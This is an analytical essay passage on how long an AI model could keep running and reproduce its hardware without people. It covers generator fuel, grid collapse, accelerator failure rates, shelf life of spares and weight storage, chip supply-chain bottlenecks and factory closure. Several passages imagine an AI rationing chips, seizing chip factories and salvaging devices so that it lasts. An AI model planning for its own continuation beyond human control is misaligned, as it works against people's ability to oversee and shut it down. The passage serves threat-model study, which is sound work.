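The Iberian blackout was far larger but destroyed almost nothing. Shortly after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and power stations disconnected to prevent damage. Each disconnection pushed the voltage up further, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Grid operators restarted the system with electricity from France and Morocco and with hydroelectric and gas plants that can start without outside power. By the next morning, nearly everyone had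 electricity again.

Large data centres mostly kept running on their diesel generators, but many of their users lost access because homes had no power and mobile phone masts shut down during the afternoon as their batteries ran out. An AI model in a Madrid data centre could have computed all day with hardly anyone nearby able to reach it. This was a mild form of containment, and it ended when the power returned. Had the blackout lasted a week, the generators would have needed more fuel than most sites store, and lorries would have had to deliver it while petrol pumps across the country were out of service.

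### How much outside help counted

Every successful recovery relied on undamaged resources elsewhere. AWS customers moved their workloads to other continents, Yandex had two undamaged data centres and a government to help it find more, and Spain drew electricity from France. A global catastrophe would remove much of this help, so the speed of these recoveries is weak evidence of how fast anyone could restore an AI afterwards.

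Even local damage strained spare computing capacity. Интерфакс's *VK и "Яндекс" после атак на ЦОДы могут получить отсрочку* reports that, according to a source, the digital ministry told the Russian government that the strikes had worsened a shortage of free computing power. About five Russian data centres had come under attack by then, and some companies were looking for space in Kazakhstan, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. If data centres everywhere run at 80% of capacity, the world can lose a fifth of them and still do all its work on the rest. Any further loss would mean shutting down some of that work. The owners of an AI would then have to compete with hospitals and banks for the remaining machines, and might not get enough to keep it running.

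Survival would also be easier for a single AI model than these events suggest. AWS and Yandex were trying to serve millions of people, whereas a model survives if one copy does. Nearly all the permanently lost data had been stored in only one place. A widely downloaded model such as Mistral's Large 4 would have survived even if all these disasters had happened at once.

### What happens with nobody on site

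Staff were present at all of these sites or arrived within hours, but Microsoft has tested how servers fare without them. In 2018, it lowered a sealed cylinder containing 855 servers onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, for just over two years. Six of them (0.7%) failed, compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in a parallel test on land. Microsoft thought that the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder and the absence of people bumping into the equipment both helped. Fourteen failures are too few for an exact comparison, but most of the servers clearly could run for two years without anyone attending to them. They still relied on a cable from the shore for power and on the cold sea for cooling, and most data centres would lose power and cooling much sooner than their servers.

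| Source of power | Likely run time without people | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre batteries | 5 to 15 minutes | They run flat |
| Diesel generators | 12 hours to a few days | Fuel; with unlimited fuel, old engine oil within weeks |
| Public grid | Hours to days | Unbalanced voltage or frequency, faults that nobody clears |
| Gas-fired plants | Hours to days | Falling pipeline pressure, automatic shutdown |
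| Nuclear plants | Until the first automatic shutdown; two years at the very most | Loss of the grid, small faults |
| Hydroelectric dams | Weeks to months, possibly years | Blocked intakes, faults that nobody resets |
| Solar panels with batteries | 10 to 15 years | Worn-out batteries and inverters |

The batteries in a data centre only have to last until the generators start, which normally takes less than a minute. The Uptime Institute's standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for two or three days. Storing much more is difficult. A diesel generator burns roughly 270 litres an hour for each megawatt it supplies, so a site the size of Yandex's in Kaluga would burn about 400,000 litres a day at full load, or more than ten road tankers. An AI could stretch the fuel by shutting down most of its servers. At 1% of the load, a three-day supply would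 in principle last most of a year, but only if the site had a generator small enough to run efficiently at that load. A diesel engine also needs an oil change every few hundred hours, or every two or three weeks of continuous running.

The grid needs people because supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls handle small changes, but operators schedule the power stations, reroute power around broken lines and restart plants that have shut down automatically. Cecil Adams, who wrote the newspaper column The Straight Dope, estimated how long the North American grid would last if nobody came to work. His informed guess, which nobody can test, was that there would be scattered blackouts within four to six hours and darkness nearly everywhere within a day, except near some hydroelectric dams.

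Gwern expected the grid to last longer, partly because no people would be drawing on it. The Iberian blackout suggests that lower demand could do as much harm as good. It began on a mild spring day, when demand was modest, and the problem was too much voltage rather than too little power. Long power lines raise the voltage when they carry little current. If everyone died at once, much of the demand would disappear over the following hours as ovens cooled and factories stopped, and nobody would switch off the surplus lines and generators.

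Fuel would be the next problem for most power stations. A coal plant keeps only hours' worth of coal in the bunkers that feed its boilers, and workers drive the machines that refill them from the heap outside. Gas flows without such work as long as the pipeline stays under pressure, but some of the compressors that maintain the pressure run on electricity. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power companies cut off customers to save the grid, including some gas producers, which further reduced the gas supply to power plants. A data centre with its own gas turbines could run without the public grid but would still need gas from the pipeline.

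Nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for 18 months to two years, but they usually shut down in a major grid failure because they suddenly have nowhere to send their power. All four Spanish reactors running on 28 April 2025 did so, and diesel generators took over their cooling. American plants generally store about seven days of diesel for this purpose. A reactor that has shut down stays off until someone restarts it. Gwern's "weeks or months" would therefore require a grid that stayed up that long, or a reactor able to supply one customer on its own.

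Dams are closer to what Gwern had in mind. Operators already run many of them from distant control rooms, the water keeps arriving, and the turbines can turn for weeks without attention. Eventually, branches and rubbish block the intake screens, a bearing overheats, or a safety relay trips and somebody has to reset it. If the surrounding grid collapses, the turbine loses its load and speeds up, and the controls stop it. An AI next to a dam would therefore need equipment that let one turbine keep powering it without the grid.

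Solar panels last longest. They lose around half a percent of their output a year, so after 25 years they would still produce about 88% of what they did when new. Inverters, which convert the panels' current into the form that the grid and most equipment use, often fail after 10 to 15 years, and a lithium battery that charges and discharges every day lasts about as long. Dust, storms and birds would cause further losses. Most home systems also switch off when the grid fails, to avoid electrocuting repair crews. An electrician could rewire one in an afternoon, but an AI without robots would depend on whoever built its solar supply having set it up for independent use.

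A cooling failure could stop an AI that still had power. In a densely packed hall, the air can become dangerously hot within minutes after the fans and pumps stop. The servers then slow down and switch themselves off, which usually saves the chips. In July 2022, when temperatures in Britain passed 40°C for the first time, Google and Oracle had to shut down equipment in London because the cooling could not keep up, even with staff on hand. Many cooling plants also evaporate water from the public supply, which relies on electric pumps. Over months without maintenance, filters clog and coolant leaks away. Running only a few servers in a large hall would reduce all these problems, and in a cold climate a server with its own fans might need no cooling plant.

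Given these run times, most running copies of today's AI would stop within hours or days without people. A few powered by a nearby dam might last weeks, and one with a well-designed solar supply might last years. The accelerators would nearly always outlast the power, so their failure rate matters mainly for an AI that has a lasting power supply, or for people who want to restart the machines later.

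### How often the hardware fails

Accelerator faults interrupt work far more often than they permanently disable the hardware. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is still one of the most detailed public records. Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 accelerators and logged every stoppage for 54 days. It recorded 419 unexpected stoppages, about one every three hours, and attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Software bugs, network cables and other parts caused most of the rest. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, because software detected the other faults, moved the work to healthy servers and restarted it.

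An upper estimate of permanent losses follows from these figures. If each of the 220 GPU and memory faults had ended the life of one accelerator, Meta would have lost

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year.

The share of dead chips was probably lower, because a reset or a repair fixes many such faults. Meta doesn't report how many chips it threw away. The count could also miss chips that failed before the run or between jobs. The fleet was new and heavily used, so the rate includes early failures from manufacturing defects but not the wear that sets in after several years.

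A separate Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), shows that counting every interruption as a dead chip would greatly overstate losses. On a cluster of about 16,000 A100 accelerators, the older generation, it found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days, or about 2.4 a year for each eight-chip server. If each failure had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 30% of its accelerators every year. A second cluster, half the size, had little more than a third of that failure rate, so the same kind of chip can fail at very different rates depending on its workload and surroundings.

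*Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American university over two and a half years, found that H100s had memory errors about three times as often as A100s, but that their other critical parts were more reliable. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the Chinese company, which owns TikTok, recorded more than 38,000 outright failures of training jobs in three months, but the causes include software and network faults as well as broken chips. None of these fleets' records isolate permanent losses, so the best available figure for a heavily used H100 is 9% a year, treated as a ceiling.

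Accelerators also need other parts to work. In the Llama 3 run, power supplies and solid-state drives each caused three interruptions, which is about 1% of servers a year for each part. Power supplies fail more often than this, because servers carry spares that take over without interrupting the run. The storage company Backblaze reported that 1.57% of its roughly 300,000 hard disks failed in 2024. These failures are close to permanent losses, because Backblaze takes failed drives out of service.

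### How long a stock of chips would last

If an AI kept all its accelerators running until they failed, and 9% of those remaining failed each year, a fleet of N would shrink to N × 0.91ᵗ after t years. Half would be gone after a little over seven years, and about 85% after twenty.

An AI that wanted to last could use far fewer at a time. With 100,000 accelerators, it might run 10,000, enough for 1,250 servers of eight, and keep the other 90,000 unpowered as spares. Only the running chips would wear out, at about 900 a year, so the spares would last

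90,000 ÷ 900 = 100 years.

The answer depends directly on the failure rate. If only one in three of the GPU and memory faults destroyed a chip, the annual loss would be 3% instead of 9%.

| Permanent loss per year among running chips | Half of a fully used fleet gone after | 10,000 running chips, 90,000 spares: spares last |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 300 years |
| 9% | 7 years | 100 years |
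| 20%, as parts age | 3 years | 45 years |

AI Impacts says GPUs last five to seven years, while Gwern expects chips in storage to last decades. These sums show how both can be right. Five to seven years is roughly how long a company keeps a chip in heavy use, and it is close to the periods over which cloud companies write off their servers. Amazon cut that period from six years to five for some equipment in 2025, and Meta moved to five and a half. Owners retire many chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI that could no longer buy newer chips would have no reason to retire working ones. It could also run its chips cooler and slower than a company would, which generally makes electronics last longer.

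A hundred years is too optimistic, though, because spares do age. If a share s of the stored chips fails each year, and the running ones use up L replacements a year, a stock of S spares lasts

T = (1/s) × ln(1 + s × S/L)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 90,000 spares and 900 replacements a year, shelf losses of 1% a year cut the hundred years to 69, and losses of 5% cut them to 36. Running fewer chips helps less than one might hope. At 5% shelf loss, an AI that ran only a single server of eight would need less than one replacement a year, yet its stock of 100,000 would last only about 180 years, because most of the chips would spoil before it could use them.

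Nobody knows the right value of s for modern accelerators. The H100 dates from 2022, so none has spent twenty years on a shelf. The silicon itself would probably be the last thing to go. Several parts around it age without any use:

- Electrolytic capacitors, common in power supplies, slowly lose their insulating layer and can fail when somebody switches them on after years in storage. Technicians can often restore them by raising the voltage gradually.
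- Moisture and sulphur in the air corrode contacts and small components. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, lost so many to corroding resistors that its operators replaced thousands of them.
- The paste and pads that carry heat from the chip to its cooler dry out, and so does the grease in fans.
- The small flash memories that hold a device's start-up software lose their charge, typically after ten to twenty years or more. Without that software, a perfect chip may not start.
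- Lead-acid backup batteries can be useless after a year or two without charging.

Dry, cool, sealed storage slows most of these, as Microsoft's cylinder did. But sites that lost power in a catastrophe would have no climate control, and a leaking roof could ruin a hall of spares in one winter. Spares also help only if something can install them. A robot would need to open servers, find faults and replace parts repeatedly for decades, while its own joints and motors wore out.

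Here too, the part that runs out first sets the limit. An AI might still have 50,000 good accelerators when its last working power supply fails. A skilled technician could adapt another type of power supply or repair the old ones with salvaged parts, and a clever AI with good robots might do the same. Today's AI could not do this itself, so the hundred-year figure applies only to the chips.

### How long stored weights stay readable

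A dormant copy has no accelerators to wear out, but the disk or tape that stores it still ages. Servers usually load their working copies from solid-state drives, which store data as electric charge that leaks away when the drive has no power. Under the industry's standard, a server drive at the end of its rated writing life must hold its data without power for at least three months at 40°C, and a similarly worn home drive for at least a year at 30°C. A lightly used drive in a cool room can hold data for many years, but after a long blackout, drives in hot, abandoned data centres might be among the first to lose their contents.

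Hard disks store data magnetically and hold it longer, though their motors and bearings can seize. In 2024, the storage company Iron Mountain said that about a fifth of the 1990s hard disks it received from music archives were unreadable. If a model's copies failed independently at that rate, the chance of losing all of ten copies over about thirty years would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The chance would be much higher if all ten were kept in the same damp cellar, because the damp could ruin them all.

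Partial damage would not always make a model unusable. A few wrong numbers among a trillion may make no noticeable difference, although an error in the wrong place can ruin the model's output. Anyone with two or three damaged copies could compare them and rebuild a good one if the damage fell in different places.

Magnetic tape is the usual choice for archives. Manufacturers say it lasts up to about 30 years in a cool, dry store, and one modern cartridge holds many terabytes, enough for several copies of Large 4. The drives are the weak point, because current ones can read cartridges at most one generation older. A tape could still be in perfect condition in 2060 but unreadable because no compatible drive works.

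Some media should last much longer. In 2020, the software-sharing site GitHub put 21 terabytes of public computer code on photographic film and stored it in a disused coal mine in Arctic Svalbard. The film's makers expect it to last 500 to 1,000 years. That much film could hold about twenty copies of Large 4. Microsoft has developed a way of writing several terabytes into a small plate of glass, and expects the data to stay readable for at least 10,000 years. These lifetimes are less certain than failure rates from drives in use, because they come from accelerated ageing tests, in which researchers heat a sample and calculate how slowly it would decay at normal temperatures.

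A file that survives for a thousand years would outlast every machine that could run it. GitHub's archive begins with a guide, readable with a magnifying glass, that explains how to decode the rest. Someone who recovered a model's weights from such an archive would also need a computer with about a terabyte of memory and a description, a few pages long, of how the model combines its numbers.

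## Studies of the industry needed to replace chips, machines and power

An AI that rationed its accelerators might make them last for decades, but the stock would eventually run out, and power supplies and batteries would probably fail first. The AI could then continue only if something made replacements. At present people make these parts, using mines, chemical works and factories across Asia, Europe and North America. How hard it would be for an AI to do without these people depends partly on how much of this industry it needs. The best evidence comes from disasters that cut off single suppliers and from engineers' designs for factories that could copy themselves.

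### From quartz to accelerator

The silicon in an accelerator comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon to about 2,000°C, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is roughly 99% pure. Chips need far purer silicon, so a chemical plant turns it into a liquid compound, distils the compound repeatedly and converts it back into solid silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion.

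A wafer company then melts the silicon in a crucible, touches the surface with a small seed crystal and pulls the seed slowly upwards. The silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal about 30 centimetres across, and the company saws this crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick. The molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible, so the crucible must also be extremely pure.

In the chip factory, machines coat each wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, add metals or insulators, and polish the surface flat. Making a leading chip takes more than a thousand such steps over about three months.

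The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. To produce it, the lithography machine drops about 50,000 beads of molten tin a second into a vacuum and hits each one with a laser, which turns the tin into a plasma that glows at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine directs it with extremely smooth mirrors. An EUV machine weighs at least 150 tonnes and has over 100,000 parts.

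The processor in an H100 has 80 billion transistors, or tiny switches, on about a gram and a half of silicon. It needs fast memory, which other factories make as thin chips and stack eight or more high. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a silicon base that carries the wiring between them.

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| High-purity quartz for crucibles | Two companies, both mining at Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
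| Chip-grade silicon | A handful, mainly in Germany, the United States and Japan |
| Large wafers | Five companies, based in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, make most of them |
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML, in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany |
| Photoresist for EUV | Mostly Japanese companies |
| Leading processors | Nearly all from TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |
| Stacked memory | Three: SK hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, an American company |
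| Insulating film for packages | Nearly all from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company |

A model is safer when copies of it are spread around the world, but production becomes more vulnerable when its steps are spread out, because the chain needs every step. An AI with an undamaged Taiwanese chip factory would still need Dutch spare parts, Japanese photoresist and Korean memory. The table understates the problem, since each company in it also depends on a narrow set of suppliers.

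### What happened when one supplier stopped

Hurricane Helene hit Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in 2024, which provided a real test of the first row of the table. The town's two mines supply over 80% of the world's high-purity quartz, according to Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*. Both stopped work on 26 September as the storm arrived, and Hunterbrook's reporters saw no production at either on 2 October. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reports that Sibelco, the Belgian owner of one mine, had suffered only minor damage and still had all its finished quartz, but needed its power restored.

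Sibelco resumed production and shipments on 10 October, two weeks after the shutdown, according to Jabil's *Sibelco Restarts Production and Customer Shipments at Spruce Pine Following Hurricane Helene*. Of the two companies, only Sibelco was operating again at that point, according to ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene*, and it was still working up to full capacity.

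Customers evidently got by on the stocks they held, so the two-week closure doesn't show how long those stocks would have lasted. A permanent closure would have been much harder to cope with. Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies* lists other sources in Russia, Brazil, India and China, but says that none can match Spruce Pine for purity, volume and ease of access. Chemical companies can also make synthetic quartz, at a higher price. The quick restart depended on people from outside the mine, including crews who repaired roads and power lines.

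The helium shock of 2026 lasted longer. Chip factories use helium to keep wafers at an even temperature, because it carries heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, all from one industrial city, Ras Laffan. Iranian strikes shut down most of the city in early March, and TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) estimates that this removed 27 to 30% of global supply. South Korea, which makes most of the world's stacked memory, gets about 65% of its imported helium from Qatar (Fortune, 2026).

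Experts disagreed about how long chipmakers' helium would last. According to Tom's Hardware, one helium consultant thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' worth, while a Taiwanese analyst thought TSMC had enough for several months. The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* puts Korean stocks at up to six months. Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* found no apparent shortage at Samsung or SK hynix, both of which also had American suppliers. The shortest estimate was therefore too pessimistic, at least for these companies.

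Recycling helped more than substitution, since nothing replaces helium well. TechInsights reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. If a factory recovers a share r, each new cubic metre does the work of

1 ÷ (1 − r)

cubic metres, so a stock that would last six weeks without recycling lasts 30 weeks at 80% and 60 weeks at 90%. The recycling equipment has to keep working, of course.

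Restoring the supply would take longer than restarting the plant. About 200 special helium containers were stranded near the Strait of Hormuz, and moving, refilling and delivering them could take months, according to an industry consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*. The next large addition to world supply was also under construction at Ras Laffan, The Deep Dive notes, so the strikes that cut the existing supply could also delay its replacement. Russia has a large new plant, but the plant's output was still rising, and sanctions kept its helium out of many markets.

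AI chips would probably have been among the last to suffer from a helium shortage. In bne IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*, a Bloomberg Economics analyst suggested that a long shortage would push chipmakers to prioritize AI chips over less profitable ones. The industry also makes many lower-value chips for cars, household appliances and telephones, and could cut production of those first.

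The war also threatened other materials. South Korea buys 90% of its imported bromine, which chipmakers use in forming circuits, from Israel, and its government began checking supplies of 14 chip materials and types of equipment that depend heavily on the Middle East (Tom's Hardware). Similarly, in 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped production at two companies that made about half the world's chip-grade neon. Prices rose many times over, but chipmakers drew on stocks, used less and bought from China. By October of that year, SK hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from equipment at a South Korean steelworks.

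These cases are good evidence that losing one input doesn't quickly stop chip production, but much weaker evidence about what happens when many inputs are lost permanently. In each case, the rest of the supply chain still worked, other countries could sell substitutes, and thousands of engineers and buyers looked for workarounds. A catastrophe that stopped world trade would remove the substitutes along with the original supplier, and stockpiles that would last weeks or months would matter very little to an AI trying to last a century.

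### Transformers

Large transformers, which change the voltage between a power station and the transmission grid or between parts of that grid, are also slow to make. They can weigh 100 to 400 tonnes, and manufacturers design most of them to order. Skilled workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, and the core requires a special magnetic steel that only one company makes in the United States. The country imports roughly four-fifths of its large transformers.

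In 2021, an American buyer waited about a year for a transformer. By 2025, the average wait was around two and a half years, and some orders took four. Most of that time is spent in a queue, because demand from data centres, solar farms and ageing grids has outgrown what the factories can produce. An EMP or a war that destroyed hundreds of transformers at once would lengthen the queue, and if the factories had no power, the orders might never be filled.

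Obtaining transformers would be a bigger problem for people restoring a national grid than for an AI running one site. A small solar farm needs only modest transformers, and many would sit unused in a dead grid. Salvaging a large one would take a crane, a special trailer and intact bridges along the route, and the unit might have been built for the wrong voltage. An AI with enough robots could presumably manage this a few times, but it would need a transformer industry if it then wanted to grow.

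### How much a factory can make of itself

Engineers use the term "closure" for the kind of independence an AI would need. It is the share of an industrial system's parts and materials that the system can make without imports. A workshop that makes everything except its electric motors has high closure, but it cannot build a second workshop until someone delivers the motors.

In the classic study, a NASA summer programme in 1980 designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) records the design, and Freitas and Zachary (1981), who both worked on it, describe it in more detail. The factory begins as a "seed" of 100 tons. Paving robots melt lunar soil into slabs for a foundation, mining robots dig up more soil, chemical plants extract the elements, and other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.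 The seed should make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

Freitas and Zachary explain that the team chose the figure of 100 tons partly because it was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because some of the equipment would stop working efficiently if it were any smaller. They add that nobody knows the smallest size of a self-sufficient machine economy, which is still true because nobody has built one since.

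To copy itself without outside supplies, a factory must be able to process all the materials it is made of, produce enough energy, and supply the information that controls the work. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough. An AI might be very good at supplying the information and still be unable to copy the factory because it lacked one part, such as a ball bearing.

The list of parts could in principle grow forever, because each machine that makes a part is itself made of parts. Freitas and Zachary give a test for this. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind calls for m further kinds, on average, that aren't yet on the list. The total is then

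N × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = N ÷ (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends with 2,000 if m is 0.5, but with 100,000 if m is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Human industry clearly does make all its own machines, so a finite list exists, but that proves closure only for an industry as large as the world's.

Materials raise a similar problem. If a factory needs a fraction O of some element, the soil contains a fraction I of it, and the plant extracts a fraction E of what is there, then each kilogram of factory requires

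R = O ÷ (E × I)

kilograms of soil. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. At 93% extraction, a factory that was 1% copper would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram it built. This is why the designers left copper out. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that a factory able to produce all 84 elements in common industrial use might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. A design that used only 18 elements could do it up to a thousand times faster.

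An AI on Earth could get materials much more easily, since copper ore contains hundreds of times more copper than lunar soil and the cables in an abandoned city are nearly pure copper. Making parts would be harder. The NASA list includes silicon, aluminium, phosphorus and boron for making chips, which was reasonable in 1980, when a good processor had tens of thousands of transistors. Modern accelerators also contain copper wiring and traces of rarer metals, and a single EUV machine weighs more than the lunar seed. The seed's computers would have had about 34 gigabytes of memory, roughly a thirtieth of what Mistral's Large 4 needs at one byte per parameter.

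### The last few percent

Earlier studies of space factories, which Freitas and Zachary cite, found that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. The remainder, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. These parts are light but hard to make, and include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Suppose a 100-tonne plant has 96% closure. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, so a stock of 40 tonnes is enough for ten copies. In general, a plant of mass M with closure c can make

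copies = stock ÷ ((1 − c) × M).

| Closure | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Copies from a 40-tonne stock | If the number of plants doubles every year, the stock runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 | the third year |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 | the fourth year |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 | the sixth year |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 400 | the ninth year |

Going from 96% to 99.9% gives the AI forty times as many copies but only about five more years of rapid growth. An AI that cared more about lasting than growing would do better to stay small. If the imported parts wear out every ten years and the spares don't age, one plant with 40 tonnes in store can replace them ten times and run for about a century. If the AI instead uses up that stock building ten copies, it has no spares left, and all eleven plants stop roughly ten years later.

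Measuring closure (the share of itself that a factory can make) by mass can be misleading, because the missing parts are usually chips, which weigh almost nothing. A processor contains a gram and a half of silicon, so a factory could make 99.999% of its own mass and still be unable to operate without imported electronics. Their low weight also makes chips easy to stockpile. Forty tonnes of bare H100 processors would be more than 25 million chips, though the packages, memory and servers around them weigh far more.

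### Starting crude and working upwards

A factory can start out incomplete. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that begins with 7.7 tonnes of advanced equipment from Earth. This equipment cannot copy itself, but it uses poor local metals to build a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy. Each later generation makes better materials and more complicated machines. The paper compares this to starting with machines from the 1700s and working back up to the 2000s within a few decades.

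The lunar industry makes 90% of its own electronics in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. It imports chips from Earth until it has built lithography machines, which themselves run on imported chips. In the slower of two main cases, people land 12 tonnes in total and end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, they land 41 tonnes and end up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots.

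Metzger and colleagues also ran the model without local chip-making. Chip imports then grew as fast as the industry, and within a few decades even tiny chips became too expensive to launch. A surviving AI that couldn't make chips would also need more of them as its industry grew, but it would have a fixed stock of old chips instead of expensive imports.

The percentages are targets that the team chose and entered into a spreadsheet, not findings. The model contains no design for a lunar lithography machine. The team expects that after another couple of decades of progress in dexterity, vision and autonomy, robots will build one as easily as people do, but it calls this assessment very rough. The main cases also assume that a 3D printer can produce half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed each generation could take ten years,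 and the machines would wear out in that time, though the team thinks casting would be faster.

The plan also relies on people on Earth to steer the early robots by remote control and supply all the engineering knowledge. An AI on its own would have to do both, but it would start with the ruins of an industrial civilisation, which contain far more material than the plan's 12 tonnes.

A third group of studies starts from the economy that already exists. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that AI and robots could set off an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines ever faster. They expected it to begin with AI systems directing human workers and progress to fully automated factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated growth in the later stage using official American statistics on what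 each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He finds that if robots and computers replaced every worker, the economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

The longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how sturdy this figure is. It falls only moderately when Binder adds the cost of robots and chips, harder mining and delays in construction. With all of these included, and factories working around the clock as in wartime, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, so it doubles in

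ln 2 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.2 years.

Binder's result is impressive if one grants the premise, but it provides little evidence about closure because the calculation assumes a fully closed economy from the start. The tables also group millions of products into broad industries, measured in dollars. An economy that makes enough machinery overall could therefore still lack a single chemical or mirror that its chip factories need to keep running, and the tables would not include that detail.

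Binder considers the possibility that some tasks will resist automation, but his answer works only while people are alive. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to do that task, and everything that depended on it could stop, even in an economy that was 95% automated.

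### Older chips, salvage and other ways out

An AI might not have to reproduce the most advanced chips. Gwern's defenders expect better software to get more out of the old chips until something simpler can replace them, and Metzger and colleagues think that crude early chips would be good enough for lunar industry. However, chips that can steer an excavator may not be good enough to run a large model, which needs far more memory.

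| Chips of | Typical memory chip | Chips needed to hold Large 4 at one byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 8 kilobytes | about 130 million |
| About 2000 | 32 megabytes | about 31,000 |
| The H200 accelerator | 3 gigabytes | about 330 |

Running Large 4 would be hopeless with the technology of 1980 but only awkward with that of 2000. A good desktop processor in 2000 could do about 4 billion simple calculations a second, and Large 4 needs roughly 104 billion to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. One processor would therefore take about 26 seconds per token, and 260 perfectly coordinated processors would produce ten tokens a second. Slow connections between them would reduce this rate considerably, but a room full of these chips could still run the model fast enough for a conversation, and a smaller model would need far fewer of them.

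An industry using the technology of 2000 would also avoid some of the worst bottlenecks. It would not need EUV lithography machines, which only one company makes, and three companies made suitable machines in 2000. But it would still need ultrapure silicon, photoresist, special gases and factories that cost more than a billion dollars each. Countries that have tried to build such an industry alone have found it difficult. In 2024 Russia, cut off from most Western equipment, announced its first home-built lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a level that leading chipmakers had reached in the mid-1990s. Russia had help with the machine from a company in Belarus.

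A single person can make a simple chip. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American student, made one with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment. In Japan, a government research institute has developed a "minimal fab", a line of machines each about 30 centimetres wide that process wafers only 12.5 millimetres across and need no clean room. These examples show that a chip factory can be small, but not that the whole industry can be, because Zeloof bought his wafers and chemicals, and so do the owners of minimal fabs.

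The smallest industry that could make a useful AI chip is therefore unknown. Someone in a garage can make a chip with a thousand transistors if others supply the materials, but making one with 80 billion involves most of the industrial world. No one has tried to find out how few machines could turn raw minerals into memory and processors as good as those of the year 2000, presumably because no company has any reason to.

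Salvaging existing chips would delay the need for new ones for a long time. The memory in about 130 phones with 8 gigabytes each would hold Large 4, and people buy more than a billion phones a year. If the owners died, the phones left behind would contain enough silicon for a great many modest computers, provided an AI had the physical means to take them apart and the skill to connect chips that weren't designed to work together. An AI could also take over existing chip factories, including several hundred EUV machines. These need constant service, fresh photoresist and replacement parts, so they would be more useful to an AI that already had a working supply chain than to one trying to restart it. Chinese engineers reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip by the end of that year, despite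 a large team and government funding.

The most ambitious reply is that an advanced AI would invent a different technology, such as Turchin's microscopic self-copying machines or computers grown or printed from common materials. Nothing in physics obviously forbids this, since living cells copy themselves from simple ingredients. But no laboratory has anything close to a general-purpose computer that builds itself, so nobody has a design for which to calculate closure. Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain why the AI would finish the invention before its old chips wore out.

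### How automated the chain is in 2026

Chipmaking still needs many workers, although parts of it are already automated. In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software decides where each box goes next. The clean room can look empty because most of the staff work in the rooms around it. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Technicians clean and repair the machines, engineers adjust the processes when too many chips fail, and ASML stations its own staff near its customers to keep the lithography machines running.

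Driving is the most automated part of mining. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and long driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia, which staff monitor from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. In May 2025, a Chinese coal mine put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at once. People still do ordinary tasks in awkward places, such as replacing tyres, repairing crushers and laying explosives.

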